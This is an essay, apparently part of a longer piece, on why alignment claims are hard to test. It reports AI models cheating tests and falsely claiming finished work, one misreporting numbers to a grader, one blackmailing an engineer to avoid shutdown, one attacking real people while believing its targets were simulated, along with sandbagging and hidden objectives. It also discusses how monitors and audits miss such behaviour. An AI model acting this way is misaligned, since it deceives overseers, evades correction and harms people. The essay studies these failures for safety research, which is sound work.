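| Claim | What a decisive test would need | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A method lowers a measured fault | A benchmark and some short training runs | Computing time, which is cheap |
| A model behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching | Tests that the model can't tell from real use, or records of real use | Realistic tests, access to private data |
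| A model has no hidden objective | A reliable way to find objectives inside a model | Instruments that do not yet exist |
| A method will still work on far more capable systems | Those systems, with the power to do serious harm | Time, then risk of harm |

Researchers can quickly test whether a method reduces a fault they know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such faults to work on, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. An agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the benchmark score to improve the method. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks matter because a method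 can raise a benchmark score without fixing the fault. Twenty-eight experienced researchers who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks did worse than the agents.

It is harder to find out whether a model behaves the same when it believes nobody is watching. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change its behavior. A model can detect from its instructions that a situation looks artificial, whereas a drug acts on the heart in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial.

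The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model may show signs of test awareness without behaving any differently. cheema (2026) looks for evidence on this in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, in a post on the online forum LessWrong titled *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's reviewers used tools that read a model's internal activity, and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much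 the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Other evidence suggests the direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in a single situation that tempts them to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the previous version's cheating rate, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

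OpenAI researchers found that tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six mishandled them more often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. That may explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

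A model can also do real harm because it believes it is in a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

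Good behaviour in tests is harder to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction m of real tasks. It recognises a fraction r of tests and always behaves well in those, but treats the rest like real tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once, researchers need about

n = 3 ÷ [m(1 − r)]

tests. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and never recognises a test, 3,000 tests are enough. If it recognises 99% of tests, researchers need 300,000, and 3,000 tests have only a 3% chance of catching it. If it recognises every test, no number is enough. Computing time is cheap, so researchers can afford a very large n, but only more realistic tests or records of real use can reduce r.

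The claim that a model has no hidden objective is harder still to test. Catching the model *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing such an objective, would disprove the claim. A long record of good behaviour supports it only weakly, because a scheming model would also behave well until it had a reason not to. Researchers therefore need a way to look inside the model. Eddy Palmer probably missed the ulcer bacteria because his stain showed them badly, and a search inside a model could miss a hidden objective in a similar way. Finding none is therefore weak evidence unless researchers know how often their method finds a hidden objective when there is one.

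Researchers have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act, because current models often state bad intentions openly, but this may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

Nobody can yet test directly whether an alignment method will work on far more capable systems, because those systems do not exist. A check on a model 4.7 times as large is useful, but it provides little evidence about a system that can do things no current model can. The early beta-blocker trials were sound, but their results stopped applying to many patients as other treatments improved. A method that makes today's models honest could likewise fail when models become better at working out what their testers want.

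### How a safety assessment could be wrong unnoticed

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a finding that a dangerous system is safe even if none of the AI agents doing the research were scheming. Their argument therefore applies even if Christiano is right that the agents would be willing to help.

In their sketch, each generation of agents works with people to estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, developers put the new agents to work, including on assessing the generation after that. The estimate has to be *calibrated*, meaning that of all the systems given a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% are scheming.

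Because the direct test is too dangerous, researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how much they can infer from the results about the new system. That judgement has no clear standard, and different people may make the same mistakes in it. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. If developers train agents on human approval of it, the agents learn what convinces people, whether or not it is correct.

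This training teaches agents to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Agents also produce more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow. When agents start to design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the later work that uses it.

Models already produce misleading work, though people still catch much of it. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of cases OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished. peralice nearly missed a subtler example. When an automatic grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the model's explanations made the grader look faulty, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

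Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to make mistakes that people would not, and think reviewers will struggle to recognise them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under a file name that reveals its purpose to the model. But the difference between agents' and people's mistakes could also help, because reviewers who make different mistakes from the researchers are more likely to catch an error that comes from a shared expectation. Geneticists kept counting 48 human chromosomes at least partly because they shared an expectation.

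Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose researchers start with a 50% probability that a new agent is scheming, and ten studies each give a result that is twice as likely if it is not. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and the studies are worthless if it is, the probability is about

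0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.1%

That is roughly fifty times higher, and a hundred more studies based on the same theory would hardly lower it. These numbers are invented, but the problem is probably worse when copies of one AI model write all the studies.

In most fields, later experiments or practical use expose mistakes like these. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this, so agents must learn to make such judgements reliably the first time.

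### Whether the history of science supports them

Bowkis and colleagues cite the history of science as evidence that human judgement is unreliable. They write that whole fields have refused to adopt well-supported ideas or have put great effort into unproductive ones. The cases of mastectomy, ulcers and continental drift only partly support this, because most of the delay came before the decisive result. That fits better with another of the paper's claims, that error correction depends on how easily people can test a hypothesis. The paper's conclusion also relies more on that claim.

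Errors can persist even when they are easy to test. Physics is the paper's example of a field that corrects itself well, but physicists left mirror symmetry untested even when a small team could have tested it, because hardly anyone doubted it. Alignment researchers could likewise leave an easy test undone because an assumption seems too obvious to check.

Later work exposed some errors that few people suspected. The puzzle of the K mesons, for example, led physicists to question mirror symmetry. But years of prescribing encainide and flecainide only reassured doctors. Practical use exposes an error only if it causes trouble that people can recognise. Many users will notice if an alignment method produces a model that flatters them, but if the method leaves a hidden objective in place, the model may work well for years.

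Iteration should correct many errors of judgement in alignment, because current systems fail in ways that people can survive and learn from. For example, AISI published its investigation of the Mythos 5 incident about three months after it happened. But iteration may not correct an error that first appears in a system capable of doing irreversible harm.

### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Charlie Griffin, who works at the same institute, describes the difficulty in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) as a frequent trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, the most informative way to test a drug is to give it to patients, but they may die if it fails. Experiments in a petri dish harm nobody, but may not show what the drug does in a person.

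Griffin thinks the trade-off is less severe for *capabilities research*, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. A developer who wants a profitable system can try it on business tasks and measure how much it earns. Mistakes cost money and may break the law, but a company can usually survive them and learn from them. Even a vague task, such as writing a good description of a company's culture, may eventually affect profits. In alignment, the direct test would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe. The safe alternative is to have people judge whether the research looks good, the proxy that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

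Medicine has many steps between the lab dish and the general public, including animal studies, small trials, and large trials that a safety board can stop. Alignment has similar middle steps for current systems, since records of real use provide fairly direct feedback at tolerable risk. Nobody has yet found an equivalent for systems that could do irreversible harm.

If AI agents can automate capabilities research but not alignment research, dangerous systems could arrive before anyone knows how to align them. Griffin points out that this could happen even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle.

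### How much of the work is ordinary science

Carlsmith considered a similar worry a year before Bowkis and colleagues published their paper, and was more optimistic. He sorts research by how people judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. Empirical science is harder to judge, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But they can check their interpretations with further experiments, and Carlsmith thinks the record of physics and biology shows they do this fairly well. He thinks people judge *conceptual* work, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, much less reliably, because they can only think and argue about it.

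Carlsmith groups much alignment research with physics and biology, because researchers train a model, see what it does and test their explanation on another model. He also expects companies to work hard on judging AI-written science, because they want to automate biology and other valuable fields. AI agents that did good empirical work could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to check conceptual work. But he warns that the wider automation of science could come too late to help, and that experiments would become expensive if researchers had to train large models from scratch to learn how to avoid scheming.

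Carlsmith does not claim that experiments are enough. A *safety case*, the argument that a particular system is safe to use, has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and he accepts that this is partly conceptual. His disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is narrower than it looks. He thinks people can probably make this judgement well enough for systems about as good at research as the best human experts, without needing much AI help on purely conceptual questions. Bowkis and colleagues worry that the judgement could go badly wrong, because people would have to make it about increasingly capable systems using evidence that AI agents produced.

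Medicine supports part of each view. Doctors could run randomised trials, which corrected many errors. But cardiologists also did plenty of ordinary empirical work on extra heartbeats and misjudged what it meant for survival, so experiments help only to the extent that people correctly judge what they measure.

### Whether AI models can judge research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how well people and models judge alignment research. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and the study recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

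The researchers agreed surprisingly little. Before discussion, one pair's scores predicted which of two proposals the other pair would prefer only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimated that other experts would choose the same proposal in 77% of these comparisons.

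The best of the 19 models tested, Fable 5, matched the experts' choice in 60% of 92 comparisons, which is only just outside the range that guessing would usually produce. If all 19 models had been guessing independently, there would have been about a 38% chance that at least one did this well. Fable 5 did improve from 48% when given more time to reason, which is some evidence of real skill. It was the only model that improved with extra reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

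Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

These results do not prove that models are bad at choosing research. A benchmark with 92 comparisons would fail to detect a true accuracy of 60% about half the time. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. More importantly, nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Anthropic accepts in its summary that human judgement has to serve as the right answer when tasks are this hard to check. A model could therefore score well by sharing the experts' errors. A panel of American surgeons in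 1960 might have largely agreed about which breast cancer trials were worth running, and would probably have ranked a trial of smaller operations last.

Models do much better when they can find out by experiment that they are wrong. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI development and measured how much compute they needed to reach a given score. Each model designed an experiment, saw the result and designed the next one. The best model, Opus 5.5, was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but their results fit Griffin's expectation that AI will improve faster at work with safe and direct feedback.

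The low agreement in *TASTE* is in tension with Carlsmith's expectation that people will judge empirical work well, since the proposals were for empirical work. But his optimism is mostly about finished research, where people can look at the results and repeat the experiment. Choosing which experiments to run is harder, and a field that chooses badly may never test the assumption that matters.

### Where the comparison with medicine and geology fails

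In some ways alignment researchers are much better placed to test claims than doctors or geologists were. They can train a model in half an hour and repeat the experiment the same day, while a cancer surgeon had to wait years to see who survived. They can also copy a model and change one thing in the copy, whereas doctors need thousands of patients to average out individual differences. One sceptic with access to the model can run a test without persuading a hundred hospitals to take part.

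Errors in claims about measured faults could therefore be corrected in days or weeks. Under the decision model described earlier, even a very small doubt would justify such a test, so delay would come mainly from researchers not thinking to run it.

The last test on a far more capable system may be impossible to undo. CAST's investigators stopped encainide and flecainide in the same month that the safety board reviewed the deaths, too late for the patients who had died but in time to protect everyone else. If a misaligned system gained enough power to stop people from switching it off, however, a clear result might come too late to protect anyone. In the decision model, the benefit of correction would have fallen to almost nothing by the time researchers learned they were wrong.

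The error about ulcers took about ten years to correct. If developers replaced their AI agents every six months, an error that lasted ten years would affect twenty generations of agents. Faster research should speed up the correction of errors that software experiments can expose, but not of errors that appear only when a system has real power.

Christiano's hope about corrigibility matters most here. If a new system were corrigible, people could stop it, find the fault and try again, so deploying it would be a repeatable test. But if they were wrong about its corrigibility, they might not get another attempt. They would therefore need good evidence of corrigibility before giving the system enough power to resist them.

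## Ways to make alignment tests cheaper or more decisive

Several of the historical errors were corrected soon after someone found a better way to test them. Silver staining revealed bacteria that Palmer's stain had missed, dated lava let geologists read stripes on the sea floor as a record of its movement, and Swedish registries cut the cost of a large trial to a small fraction of the usual amount. AI researchers are now looking for similar shortcuts for testing claims about alignment.

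### Planting a flaw to see who finds it

Researchers can measure how often a search finds a hidden objective by training a model to have one, giving the model to auditors who don't know what the objective is, and counting how often they identify it. Laboratories check a stain in much the same way, by applying it to tissue they know contains the bacteria.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in how it was graded, then trained it to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same teams could not try again because they already knew the answer.

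*AuditBench* gets more data by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit from scratch as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in separate copies of an open model. For example, one copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using 3,000 sample conversations that show it for some copies and 40,000 invented documents that describe it for others. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder and a stricter method, which produced 56 models. The agent questioned a model, submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

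The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool raised this to 58% by having a second model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped less. One meant to make models more honest lowered the success rate to 22%, partly because models then reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on those.

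How researchers had planted the flaw affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool it used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but only 22% of the time with models that had learned it from conversations and had the stricter training. With the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

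These rates show how much a clean audit should reassure researchers. Suppose they think a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden objective, and suppose their audit never raises false alarms. If the audit finds 58% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the probability to about 9.5%. If it finds 22%, a clean result lowers it only to about 16%. Real audits do raise false alarms, and *AuditBench* can't measure how often, because every one of its models has a planted flaw.

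Repeating an audit with the same method helps less than it seems to, because the method tends to miss the same things each time. An auditing agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Using several different tools is therefore better than doing many runs with one. Agents also misread good evidence, though. One tool's summaries correctly described the planted behaviour, a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents mistook it for flattery.

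Planted flaws are doubtful stand-ins for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a flaw into a model changes a small and fairly readable part of it, while a fault that arose during normal training could be more spread out and harder to find. Some of the planted behaviours also appear in ordinary answers, whereas a scheming model would wait for an opportunity. On the other hand, these models were specially trained not to confess, and current models with natural faults often state their intentions openly. For scheming, though, the measured rates are probably too optimistic. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify them.

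### Letting AI agents run the experiments

Automated research makes some tests much cheaper. Chen and colleagues used agents to reduce ten measurable faults, and the agents tried 1,601 methods in total. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers who supplied rival ideas.

The agents' win over human researchers is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it did. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison was not direct.

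They also ran a small version of the plan to have each generation of AI systems align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

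Cheap experiments can have low statistical power. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and with five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed. But ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, so the methods probably did some damage.

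The agents also tended to agree with one another. They read the same literature, and 98% of their methods against flattery used the same basic approach. They did switch on two of the faults when another approach scored better, but if a standard approach has a flaw that the benchmarks don't measure, more experiments of the same kind won't reveal it. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents re-running the same method to get a lucky score. The model that reviewed the suspected cases was the same one that powered the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

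All ten faults were inexpensive to test because each already had several public benchmarks, showed up within minutes in small models, and could do no harm in a test. They were also common, because Chen and colleagues chose models that still had plenty of room to improve. Suppose a model misbehaves in half of all tests and a new method halves that rate. About 55 tests of each version are enough to detect the improvement, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 tests, detecting the same halving takes about 470,000 tests of each version, which is expensive when each test is a task that lasts for days.

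Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous faults to have no benchmark, and so no score for an agent to improve, because the faults are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure.

### Checking one proxy with another

Alignment researchers can rarely measure the outcome they care about, but they can check one proxy against another that is as different from the first as possible.

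Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the obvious remedy, which was to train a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI system behaves well. Plain examples reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave thoughtful reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and adding more of them reduced it to about 1%.

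Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. On the original test, this worked as well as training on test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. That test alone would have shown no difference in how well the two methods worked. But in a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour, the training on advice did better, while training on test-like dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour. The researchers call the test-like training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

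Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

A second proxy helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. If a model recognises both as tests, it can pass both and still behave badly in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to deal with this by making its tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) simulated a coding assistant inside an AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research. The team found no confirmed sabotage, and none of the four models tested could reliably tell records of the simulation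 from records of real use. However, two of the models could still distinguish test scenarios from real ones when asked to.

A second test also becomes less useful as a check once researchers choose methods by their score on it, because the test becomes another target. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by choosing a method by its score on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, and keeping an automated audit for the final check. In the Opus 4.8 experiment, though, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score itself, so the 65% did not get this kind of independent check.

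### Scoring AI researchers on finished work

If AI agents are to do alignment research, people need to know how good their judgement is on questions that are hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on questions people have already answered. Researchers would give an agent the early notes and code from a project and see how well it continues the work compared with people. The project would have finished after the agent's training data ends, so the agent could not have memorised the result. Older models would be useful because more research has finished since their training data ends.

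In one proposed test, agents would forecast groups of related events, which would show whether they can combine evidence that isn't independent. In another, one team would use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find them with its own agents. In a third, non-experts would use AI help on problems that experts can mark, which would show whether the help improves their judgement or only their confidence.

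These are proposals, and Bowkis and colleagues report no results from them. They would fill a gap, because existing tests of research judgement mostly compare a model's opinion with people's opinions. *TASTE* did this, and so do some newer tests from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one of these tests, models designed new evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff are probably right, but confirming that would require running the evaluations.

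When finished research is used as an answer key, the accepted answer may itself be an established error. In 1952, an agent that looked at human cells and counted 46 chromosomes would have been marked wrong, because the accepted count was 48. The method works best with results that later work has confirmed in several ways, and alignment is a young field with few of these. The method also needs a fair number of them, since by the same formula it takes about 200 independent questions per agent to distinguish one that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

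### Assessors inside the companies

Some of the most useful evidence about AI systems already exists inside the companies that build them, and outsiders mainly need permission to see it. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it was giving a team from METR much the same access as its own employees. The team's six members have company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and the design of its models. According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

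OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, as Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these tests covered risks including scheming and deception.

Access to Anthropic's private risk report has already revealed a discrepancy that outsiders could not have found. In its public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it considered a figure above two plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought they might already have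 crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

The public still sees little of the evidence. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For this project Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the one it described in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers. Readers at least know that something is missing, while geologists often did not know this when the US Navy held the depth charts. But readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion, whereas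 sceptical oceanographers could look for magnetic stripes in their own data.

Critics doubt that METR can act as a real check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has few staff, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. The objection seems right about METR's authority but is less persuasive about METR's usefulness, since METR did publish a disagreement with Anthropic.

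Funding is another difficulty. METR took no payment for its assessment, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to do similar work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such assessors should see or how they should report it.

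Access makes evidence easier to get, but the evidence may still be inconclusive. METR writes that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. METR was studying how fast research is moving, which is probably easier to determine than whether a model has a hidden objective.

### Systems more capable than any yet built

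All of these tests can be run only on systems that already exist. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people, whose misbehaviour is often easy to spot. Kutasov and colleagues used their methods on every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

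The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 comes closest, because the target was more capable than the agent working on it, though only slightly (158 against 156 on an index of general capability). Developers might try to cover a much larger gap in steps of that size, testing each system with the help of the one before, but the risk would accumulate. If each step has an independent 2% chance of passing a misaligned successor as safe, the chance that this happens at least once in ten steps is about 18%. The risk may also jump at some point, for instance at the first system that recognises every test or the first that could prevent people from switching it off. A good record on the earlier steps would be little evidence about that one.

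For now, any claim about how a far more capable AI system would behave is an extrapolation from weaker systems. There is no existing record to check it against, as geologists had with the magnetic stripes on the sea floor.
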